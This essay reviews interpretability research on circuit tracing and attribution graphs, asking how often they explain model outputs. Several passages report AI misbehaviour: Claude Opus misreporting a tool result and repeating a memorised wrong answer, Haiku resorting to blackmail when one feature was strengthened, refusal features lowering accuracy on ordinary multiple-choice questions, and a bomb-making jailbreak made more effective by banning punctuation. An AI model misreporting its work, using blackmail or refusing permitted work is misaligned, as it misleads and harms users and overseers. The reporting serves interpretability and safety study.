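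Researchers often judge a circuit by replacing the activity outside it, for example with activity recorded on another prompt, and checking whether the model still gives similar output probabilities. This score, usually called faithfulness, measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output, not whether the model uses that mechanism. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size and tested whether the one with the better score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

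On the four language-model tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points of agreement. The error rate rose to between 37.6% and 44.1% of pairs when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros.

They think the replacement itself is partly to blame, because it gives the parts inside the circuit inputs they would never normally receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had consistently ranked the wrong way round and restored some of the original activity outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The 100 pairs were not a random sample, so the 96% rate may not hold for all mistakes.

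Agreement with the model's answers can't show which mechanism is right either. For one of the small models, a search method found 30 different circuits of the same size as the known one, and on average they matched the model's answers on 100% of new prompts. At most one of the 30 can be the known circuit, though some may differ from it only in connections that hardly matter.

Making circuits smaller can also make them less faithful to how the model works. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines models trained to have few connections, which makes their circuits easier to read. It gives four lines of evidence that the method used to prune these models to small circuits produces unfaithful ones, and argues that researchers who aim only for small circuits that perform well may end up with misleading explanations.

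### Errors that satisfying insight would not catch

People who judge a graph by whether it gives them satisfying insight are unlikely to notice a skipped step, because skipping makes the graph shorter and easier to follow. They would see a complete path from the prompt to the answer, with few error nodes. An intervention might not reveal the problem either, since researchers use the graph to choose which features to test, and the graph omits the skipped step.

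They could also fail to notice that an edge with the right direction is far too strong or too weak, because they rarely check the size of effects. They could also accept an explanation that holds only while attention is fixed, like the one about "However" in the jailbreak.

Anthropic estimated that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. That quarter probably includes many graphs that nobody tested, because Lindsey and colleagues attempted interventions only after choosing their case studies. If one in five of the satisfying graphs showed the wrong mechanism, the method would have explained 20% of the prompts correctly instead of 25%.

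## What has been measured on models that anyone can inspect?

Outsiders can trace as many prompts as they like on an open model and publish the failures along with the successes. They can't count the method's failures on Haiku. Since March 2025, several groups have traced open models and measured how much of a computation their graphs capture and how many of the parts have a meaning that can be described. None of these studies reports the share of prompts for which an attribution graph explained the output, so their results can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of a quarter.

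### Prompts with a known answer

Researchers started with prompts for which they already had an idea of what the graph should show. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated *circuit-tracer* on two prompts that Anthropic had explained on Haiku. In the Dallas experiment, swapping Texas for California required much larger changes to feature activations on Gemma-2 2B than on Haiku. The researchers set the Texas features to minus four times their normal activation and the California features to ten times theirs, and Gemma answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 30%. On Haiku, a factor of two in each direction had produced a probability of 97%.

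The second prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to minus twice their activation, Gemma continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the sport stayed the same, as the graph predicted, although Jordan never played for the Celtics.

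Both experiments worked, but they used prompts on which the method had already succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones. Hanna and colleagues point out that nobody had yet used circuits to systematically study refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collected more cases in the joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. They describe the graphs on small open models as "generally sensible", with some missing pieces and some components that nobody could interpret. The small models' behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's. Some graphs were readable but left the mechanism unclear. For example, to find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside features for "-ent" itself. The models may combine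 these rough rules, or the transcoder may have split a single rhyme feature into pieces.

On other prompts, error nodes stopped the researchers from tracing the important circuits at all. They write that this happened in "many cases" but give no number.

### Comparing a graph with a known mechanism

A graph is easier to judge when the mechanism is already known from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes such a test on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The next number should be above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small suppress years earlier than the starting year and promote later ones.

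Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew the graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely answers, it picked the 16 features with the strongest edges, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly promoted or suppressed each possible ending year.

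The transcoder contained features that promote larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. But the individual features matched the known neurons only loosely. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. After 1790 it would still promote 62, even though 1762 is before the war began. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 1711. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task needs. A fourth promotes even numbers after odd starting years.

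Features like these can still produce the right answer together. For example, one that raises the probability of large numbers everywhere and another that raises the probability of numbers just above 11 could together produce "18" without either comparing two years. A graph of this one prompt would then look like a small lookup table, even if GPT-2 uses a general rule.

Goodfire suggests two explanations for the mismatch. It calculated each feature's effect in isolation, so it may have missed interactions between features. It also selected the features using a single prompt, and combining many prompts might remove distracting features and leave a circuit closer to the known one. Goodfire hand-picked the features it describes for being clear or interesting, so they don't show what share of the 160 made sense.

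Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar mismatch for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show features that respond to particular combinations of inputs, with no sign of the helix. The joint report attributes this partly to training, which rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its arrangement in the model. Each graph also explains only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so a general rule for addition might become visible only across many graphs.

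To count successes on such tasks, researchers would have to decide whether a graph that explains 1711 but misses the rule for other years is a success. The success rate for the same graphs could vary greatly depending on how strict the standard is.

### Averages over many graphs

Replacement scores are easier to collect in bulk because a program can calculate them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues averaged them over 260 curated prompts to compare transcoder designs on GPT-2. As on Anthropic's research model, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, though not dramatically.

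Training a transcoder to match GPT-2's final output as well as its MLP layers brought the replacement model's output probabilities closer to GPT-2's, reducing the KL divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the output the graphs trace back to the prompt, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a match rate, such as the 59% token accuracy that Goodfire reports for its transcoder, is a poor substitute for measuring the graphs themselves.

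An average replacement score doesn't show how often graphs are usable. If all 260 graphs scored about 0.72, most might be worth reading. If half scored 0.95 and the other half 0.49, the average would be the same, but a researcher would probably give up on many of the lower-scoring graphs. The full distribution of scores would distinguish these cases.

*DifFRACT*, the 2026 study of image generators, shows how much the explained share can vary within one model. FLUX.1[schnell] processes the prompt and the image in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. In graphs for text features, other features supplied 84% of the target's input. In graphs for image features, other features supplied 46%, error nodes supplied 30%, and the starting image noise and prompt supplied 12%. The rest was lost to pruning and to a cut-off for very small contributions. The error nodes also include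 features that the program found but didn't trace because it reached its budget limit, so a larger budget would move some of that 30% into the feature share.

On 30 targets, tripling the computing time only modestly raised the rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects, from 0.66 to 0.69, and doubled the number of nodes left after pruning.

The study also built 80 graphs, using 20 pairs of a prompt and a target feature at each of the four steps in which FLUX turns noise into a picture. The text stream's share of influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and it fell for all 20 pairs. A single graph could not have supported this conclusion. The calculation didn't require anyone to label nodes, which is probably why building 80 graphs was practical.

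### How many steps have a describable meaning?

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, count describable steps automatically. Their method, ACC++, is the prompt-by-prompt tracing of attention mentioned earlier. It works on the original model, so it needs no transcoder. In the notation used earlier for attention, the score a head gives to position k from position q is

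score(q,k) = x(q)ᵀ · Ω · x(k), where Ω = W_Qᵀ·W_K

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into simple pieces, each of which pairs one direction at q with one direction at k:

score(q,k) = Σᵣ σᵣ · (uᵣ·x(q)) · (vᵣ·x(k))

Here uᵣ and vᵣ are the two directions of piece r, and σᵣ is its strength. ACC++ treats what each earlier component (an attention head, an MLP layer or the token itself) writes along each of these directions as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the name "Mary" and the threshold is 20%. If removing the top signal lowers the weight to 40% and removing the next lowers it to 15%, ACC++ records those two signals as the cause. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

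The traces covered 100 random prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They contained 13,406 signals in GPT-2 Small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M (a small open model from EleutherAI) and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. For each signal, a language model wrote a short description based on the texts where the signal was strongest. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts and a set of random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted those texts significantly more often than the random ones, after a correction for the large number of tests.

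By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Franco and colleagues say that the test is meant to separate signal from noise and does not fully measure how good a description is. They also call interpretations that rely on a language model as judge "suggestive but not conclusive". The margins of error are about one percentage point, but all the signals come from 100 sentences of one kind, so the figures could differ substantially on other tasks.

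These are rates per step, and an explanation usually needs several steps in a row. If a path runs through three signals and each has an independent chance of being interpretable, the whole path is readable with a probability of

- GPT-2 Small: 0.63³ ≈ 25%
- Gemma-2 2B: 0.31³ ≈ 3%

In practice the chances are probably not independent, because signals on the same path often concern the same thing. Even so, a two-to-one gap between the models at each step could become much larger for whole explanations.

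The circuits also vary widely between tasks and models. In Gemma, the average circuit has 87 nodes for the "Mary" prompts and 8 for choosing the right gendered pronoun. Circuits in GPT-2 Small depend strongly on which name comes first, whereas those in Pythia depend more on the wording of the sentence. A set of prompts that covers the main variations for one model could therefore miss those that matter for another. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to send a signal.

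Neuron-based tracing also avoids the transcoder, but its evaluation on subject-verb agreement measured how well a circuit performs the task, not how many prompts it explains.

### How the choice of test changes the result

Success rates can also differ because researchers test the same circuit in different ways. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that runs several such tests on one circuit. Its circuits are made of a model's own components, such as attention heads, so they are not attribution graphs. One test pushes the activity outside the circuit towards what it would be on an altered prompt (patching). Another removes that activity (ablation), in these experiments by setting it to zero. On both tests, a score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's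 normal preference for the right answer.

The researchers ran six methods of finding circuits on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, for which earlier work had identified 15 important heads:

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
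| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

EAP-GP finds more of the known heads than any other method and has a perfect patching score, but it looks like a failure when judged by its ablation score. CD-T does well on both scores, although none of the known heads are among its top components, most of which are MLP layers. ACDC does poorly partly because the experiment forced every method to return a circuit of the same size.

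Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on two tasks in each of six open models. With an arbitrary success threshold of 0.75, the method would succeed in all 12 cases when scored by patching and in 6 when scored by ablation. On the "Mary" task, the circuit for Gemma-2 2B scored 1.00 by patching and 0.24 by ablation, and it did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. Neither score is clearly the right one. Geng and colleagues found that replacing everything outside a circuit with zeros often ranks the worse of two circuits higher.

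The toolkit paper also reports that it did not measure whether circuits stay the same across random seeds, except in a dedicated stability test, or whether an intervention based on a circuit has a consistent effect when the circuit is found again with a different seed. Without the second measurement, a successful intervention could be partly luck.

Another useful test is whether a graph does better than a simpler method. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one. *DifFRACT* suppressed FLUX's "red" image feature along with three text features, and compared different ways of choosing those three. The comparison used 8 prompts with 30 random seeds each, and a person labelled the images without knowing which method had produced each one.

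| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-percentage-point advantage on colour was not statistically significant. Its main advantage was that the intervention destroyed fewer objects. It destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, about 33 of 240, and 30 of those came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the strawberry every time. On the other seven prompts it destroyed about 3 objects in 210 images.

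### Counting the graphs that led nowhere

For its case studies, the *DifFRACT* team also inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at between 50 and 100 nodes in each. It kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis that an intervention could test, deciding this before it knew whether the intervention would work. This record is better than the Haiku study's because readers know roughly how many graphs the case studies came from. But a graph can suggest a testable hypothesis without correctly explaining an output, so the share of graphs kept would be an upper limit on the share that gave correct explanations, unless some of the discarded graphs were accurate but uninteresting.

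Someone could get another count by sampling at random from the more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia and judging each one. But many users probably traced prompts from tutorials, such as the Dallas one, so the sample would include too many of these.

### Would a rate carry over to a closed model?

Even a well-measured success rate on Gemma would not tell us the rate on Haiku. The most direct way to transfer it would be to measure the rate for each type of prompt on the open model, then weight the rates by how common each type is in the use of the closed model:

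expected rate = Σ (share of prompts of type i) × (success rate on type i)

This corrects for a different mix of prompts, but it assumes that each type of prompt has the same rate in both models, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with 590,000 features on 100 million tokens, while Anthropic trained its largest Haiku transcoder, with 30 million features, on about 16 billion. A larger transcoder can represent more concepts, but Haiku also has more concepts to represent. Reconstruction errors are not a reliable way to compare the two, even though they are similar. The GPT-2 transcoder with a replacement score of 0.723 left 22.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, close to Haiku's 21.7%. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the relation between reconstruction error and replacement score depends on the transcoder's design even within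 GPT-2, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold between GPT-2 and Haiku.

Goodfire trained its transcoders on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. That should be enough for tracing a sentence about the length of a war, but a transcoder trained only on web pages may have few features for what happens when an assistant refuses a request. Its success rate on factual sentences could therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on the prompts that matter most for the safety of a commercial assistant.

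The same prompt can be difficult for one model and easy for another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma gave "Austin" a much lower probability than Haiku did. Many studies of open models avoid hard prompts, and Franco and colleagues compared circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly. On a weak model, this filter excludes prompts that a stronger model would answer correctly, perhaps by a longer chain of steps that is harder to trace.

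It is unclear whether larger models should have lower success rates. The share of interpretable signals fell from 63% in GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to 31% in Gemma, with about 2 billion, but this comparison covers only three models from different developers on a single task. The Dallas experiment gives some evidence in the other direction, since a much weaker intervention had a larger effect on Haiku than on Gemma. Larger models may have clearer internal concepts, making each step easier to name, but they may also use more steps, making the whole answer harder to trace.

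Tracing the same prompts on models of several sizes from one family could help show whether success rates on open models extrapolate to closed ones. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, all trained by their own team. If the success rate stayed about the same across these sizes, extrapolating to a closed model would be more reasonable. If it rose or fell steadily, the trend would at least show the direction of the error. This comparison would not test the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku, because the available cross-layer transcoders cover only Gemma-2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

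Such a study would also have to keep its prompts short. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia limited Qwen3-4B graphs to 64 tokens and did not yet support interventions on that model. Researchers can avoid this limit by running the software themselves, but larger graphs need more memory and take longer to read.

The causes of failure should carry over to closed models better than the rates. The attention gap, for example, comes from the way the graph is built, so it affects small and large models alike. If a method fails on multiple-choice questions in Gemma because the choice happens in attention, we should expect the same failure in a closed model where the choice also happens in attention, though we can't predict how often.

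## Have later claims about closed models come with failure rates?

Success rates on open models are a poor guide to closed ones, so a rate for a closed model has to come from its developer. Since March 2025, Anthropic has published claims about the internal mechanisms of at least four of its models. Some include a rate for a particular experiment, such as how often an intervention restored the right answer. But no new figure has turned up for the share of prompts on which circuit tracing works, either for Claude 3.5 Haiku or for a newer model.

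### Case studies of one or two prompts

Anthropic's interpretability team posts short monthly updates and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. One of these, Kauvar (2025) in *Circuits Updates*, shows what a single attribution graph can reveal. Kauvar told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. Without the instruction, or when told that it was a graduate student, it gave the right answer, 3√3. In the graph, features for preschool lead to features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which boost an "I don't know" feature.

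When Kauvar strengthened the first of these features and asked Haiku its age, Haiku answered "I'm 5 years old!" This supports the feature's label, but it doesn't test whether the feature leads to "I don't know" on the square-root question. A closer test used a feature for hard problems. That feature is active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona answers. Turning the feature on for 25 made the persona more likely to refuse.

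Kamath and colleagues went slightly beyond single prompts in their July 2025 work on attention, testing whether the heads that respond differently to a yellow and a red banana also help Haiku check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6, and the same heads responded differently to the true and the false statement. The heads matched the second number against a feature for numbers that are five apart, and Haiku didn't seem to work out the sum first. The researchers say more work is needed to find out which other properties these heads can check.

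### Harmful intent and multiple-choice questions

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested a mechanism on a set of 129 questions. Haiku often picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user first states a harmful purpose. The team wrote the questions, each with two options, and paired each one with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered all 129 correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

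Haiku's score is about what guessing would give. A model that recognised the right answer and always chose the other one would score 0%, so Haiku's score suggests that something interfered with its choice instead of reversing it. But the score alone can't rule out that Haiku reversed its answer on about half of the questions.

The researchers first checked whether Haiku still represented the right answer internally. They used the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues had found on the World War II question. When the user stated a harmful purpose, these features were less active on the right option, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on it than on the wrong option. The researchers left the other 7% for future work.

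They then asked whether a later part of the model was flipping a correct choice made by the attention heads that select answers. These heads often attended more to the wrong option than the right one, so the problem had to arise in the heads themselves or earlier.

QK attribution identified the pairs of features responsible. The usual pair, a "correct answer" feature on an option and a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question, still raised the option's score, but pairs of "harm detection" and refusal features lowered it.

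Suppose the right option has a score of 5 and the wrong one has a score of 2. After softmax, the right option gets 95% of the attention the two share. If the harm and refusal features lower the right option's score by 4 and the wrong option's by 1, both scores become 1 and the options get equal attention. Haiku's answer then depends on small differences between the options.

One refusal feature stood out. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it is active where Haiku detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When they suppressed it, accuracy on the 129 questions rose from 48.1% to 93%. This recovered about 58 of the 67 correct answers Haiku had lost because of the harmful statements, or 87%. Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through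 attention.

The researchers thought the refusal feature might interact with the "correct answer" features, but that interaction was negligible. The refusal feature's interaction with "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer-selecting head.

If this explanation is right, changing the "harm detection" features should also restore the right answers, but this worked only partly. Suppressing the feature on the right option didn't consistently help. Strengthening it on the wrong option, to make that option seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene earlier in the model and in more layers.

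They suggest Haiku may build up its assessment of harm from many features across many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

The base model, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The later training therefore seems to bring out the behaviour, but the researchers don't know whether it created the mechanism or used an existing one.

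### What a dataset shows that one prompt can't

A success on a single prompt is weak evidence of how often a mechanism operates. If a mechanism operates on only 5% of prompts of some kind, a researcher who tests one of them at random still has a one in twenty chance of seeing it work.

With 129 questions, we can estimate the failure rate. If they were a random sample of similar questions, suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature would probably restore accuracy to between 87% and 96%. The model still got about nine questions wrong. These might be the same 7% on which the "correct answer" features favoured the wrong option, but the researchers don't say.

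However, the 93% is a rate for one intervention on one kind of question, not the share of prompts that an attribution graph can explain. Every question was easy enough for Haiku to answer without the harmful statement. The researchers also seem to have tested the feature on the same questions they used to find it, so it might do worse on new ones.

Researchers can also find a mechanism that holds on nearly every prompt in a dataset and still understand little of what the component does outside that dataset. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that attends between places and people. Given a sentence that mentioned Messi and Modrić, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They guessed that it picks out the item that doesn't belong.

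To test this, the researchers generated 185 sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country, when one of the five is somewhere else. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. Random attention would produce this result about 20% of the time. But when the researchers returned to ordinary text, the pattern was hard to see. Some of the examples on which the head was most active weren't about places, and others had no odd one out.

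In one of these texts, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", onto which an earlier head had copied Zambia features. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as their explanation predicts. With the other African countries, the median was 0.27. The explanation does not account for why attention from "Ivory Coast" is so much higher than from most other countries. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does with places.

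### Features that look alike

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a problem that can affect any attribution graph, where two features look alike but only one matters for the answer. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass, two features both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature represented colour codes in programming. On a prompt asking for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

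They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt and suppressing the others didn't. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered, and scored the right feature's position as

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. For example, putting the right feature second out of four scores 0.33. When Opus saw only the texts that most activate each feature, it scored 0.457, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the later features that each one connects to improved it to 0.355.

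Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also chose features that are hard to tell apart, so most features are probably easier to identify. But researchers often label the features in a graph using the same two kinds of evidence that gave a score of 0.446.

The same researchers also used downstream connections to study Claude Haiku 4.5 in a blackmail scenario, which it usually recognises as a test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The researchers don't report how often the model resorted to blackmail.

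### Claims in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, published alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes attribution graphs for "some transcripts of interest". Anthropic built these graphs from crosscoders, which learn one set of features across several layers, instead of the transcoders it had used on Haiku in March 2025.

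During testing, Opus sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic used a graph to help decide whether Opus meant to deceive the user. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's result, competed with a feature for numbers ending in 91, from an answer Opus had already computed while reading the question. The second feature determined the number Opus reported. Anthropic concluded that this explained the misreport better than intentional deception did.

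This use of a graph matters more than explaining why Haiku talks like a preschooler, because it affects how worried we should be about Opus. But Anthropic describes only one graph for one episode of a recurring behaviour, so other episodes could have a different cause. It also doesn't describe testing the graph with an intervention. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make Opus report 492.

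The graph also explains only where the number came from. Deception features were active after Opus wrote 491, and other evidence suggested that Opus then recognised its report as false. Anthropic therefore concludes that Opus came to interpret its own behaviour as misleading.

The other graph also covers only one transcript, in which Opus was solving a geometry problem from training. Opus repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, which was correct, and then wrote 48. It had been rewarded for answering 48 because of an error in the training data. Anthropic traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Opus was reading the problem, which supports the idea that Opus had memorised the wrong answer.

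In the same system card, Anthropic gives rates for things a program can count. For example, one class of features for awareness of being tested was meaningfully active in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, and a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attribution graphs it tried or how many were useful.

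Counting successful graphs takes a lot of work because a person has to interpret each one. Finding the right features to start from can also be difficult. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) write in *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

### Claims about the whole model

Some later claims concern a model's general organisation instead of its answer to a prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper describes the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the directions in a model's activity that make it more likely to output a particular word, now or later. The method averages over 1,000 prompts to avoid picking up effects specific to one prompt.

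The paper argues that these directions form a small set of shared representations that "many circuits read from and write to". Its evidence for this claim is that they connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. Many of the examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A per-prompt success rate would not directly test whether the representations are shared, because one could be widely shared even if nobody can trace how the model uses it on a given prompt.

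The paper does report that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although an extension can handle longer phrases. It also reports that the lens's results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

### The claims side by side

The table also includes a claim about features rather than a circuit. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the features active on English text and its French translation, and found more overlap in the last sentence of a paragraph than in the first.

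| Source | Model | Claim | Prompts tried | Success rate | Failures described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, July 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Pairs of features explain where heads attend | A few case studies | None | Error nodes hid part of the World War II trace |
| Kauvar, August 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A child persona boosts "I don't know" | One, with variants | None | None |
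| Jermyn and Gurnee, September 2025 | Not named | No circuit claim | Paired English and French paragraphs | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Goel and colleagues, November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A refusal feature draws attention away from right answers | 129 questions | 93% accuracy after suppressing it | 7% of cases unexplained; error terms; one test inconsistent |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus reported an answer it had already computed, and memorised a wrong one | One transcript for each | None | None for the graphs |
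| Luger and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A head attends to the city that doesn't belong | 185 generated sentences | 98% | Pattern unclear on ordinary text |
| Goel and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 in one example | Later connections help show which feature matters | 10 groups of features | Normalised rank of 0.355 | Problem "far from solved" |
| *Verbalizable Representations*, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in many examples | Many circuits share a small set of representations | 1,000 to build the lens | Not a claim about single prompts | Single-token concepts only; noisy early layers |

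The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be combined or compared. They also don't show that reporting has become better or worse. The March 2025 paper on Haiku already included single-prompt case studies, a random sample of 25 poems, and the estimate of about a quarter.

### The search for a newer figure

None of the later documents checked repeats, updates or replaces the figure of about a quarter. Kamath and colleagues come closest, writing that the missing attention information made the original graphs useless for "many prompts", but they give no number. The search covered seven of the 21 posts that Transformer Circuits Thread lists between 28 March 2025 and 6 July 2026: the July 2025 paper on attention, the May 2026 paper on attention heads, and the monthly updates for August, September and November 2025 and for May and June 2026. It also covered the opening of the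 July 2026 paper, and the alignment case studies and welfare chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card.

The search did not include the other posts, Anthropic's other 2026 system cards (such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview), or other developers' publications, so any of these could contain a newer figure.

Anthropic's earlier figure for Haiku can't be applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimated it using a different kind of feature and presumably short prompts. For Opus, it chose transcripts because something in them looked odd. These could be harder to explain than ordinary prompts, or easier if the odd behaviour has one clear cause.

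## What can a circuit claim support if most attempts fail?

Researchers might use a graph like the one for Dallas to claim that a mechanism exists, for example that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt. They might also claim that the mechanism is common, for example that Haiku usually answers such questions in two steps, or that a dangerous mechanism, such as a plan to deceive the user, is absent. A method that fails on about three-quarters of prompts can still provide good evidence that a mechanism exists, but it provides weak evidence of how common the mechanism is and very weak evidence that another one is absent.

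### Claims that a mechanism exists

A successful trace of one prompt, such as the Texas swap by Lindsey and colleagues, is still mostly credible when tracing fails on other prompts. Most failures leave researchers with a graph they can't read, and they don't publish mechanisms based on such graphs.

The failure rate matters if some wrong graphs look convincing and pass their tests. Suppose a team traces 100 prompts and finds the true mechanism on 20. The graphs for the other 80 are wrong, but 5% of the wrong graphs look convincing and pass an intervention test by luck. The team would then publish 24 mechanisms, of which 4, or 17%, are wrong. If the method had found the true mechanism on only 5 prompts, about 5 of the other 95 graphs would have passed by luck, and about half of the published mechanisms would be wrong.

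How much a low success rate matters depends on how the graphs are tested. Many kinds of damage to a model would make "Austin" less likely, so a wrong graph could easily pass a test that checks only for that. It would rarely predict correctly that one change gives "Sacramento" and another gives "Atlanta". According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), many current interpretations can't be tested in this way, and several features can seem to influence the same behaviour with no principled method for picking the true cause. Researchers could draw a random sample of satisfying graphs, write down a specific prediction for each, and test it. If many of the predictions failed, critics of selected cases would have a stronger argument. If nearly all of them held, it would be reasonable to trust individual case studies whatever the success rate.

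### The microscope argument

Lindsey and colleagues' comparison with a microscope is a broader argument for using selected examples. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that early sciences are often qualitative. People discovered cells long before cancer researchers could use white blood cell counts, and spectral lines long before Bohr connected them to electron orbits. On this view, it is too early to demand a success rate from circuit tracing in 2025, because researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can count it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also compare understanding AI models to biology in the joint report by five organisations, so the view isn't confined to Anthropic.

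A single readable graph can also lead to experiments that don't need a graph. In the cosine example, the graph suggested that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer. The team then changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku consistently produced working that ended at the new number. When the problem was the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, the suggested answers did not change its final answer.

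The researchers ran a similar experiment on the bomb-making jailbreak. The evidence suggested that Haiku needed to start a new sentence before it could begin refusing, so they asked it not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. Outsiders can run tests like these on a closed model because they only have to send it text. The number of other graphs the team abandoned doesn't affect whether the results hold up.

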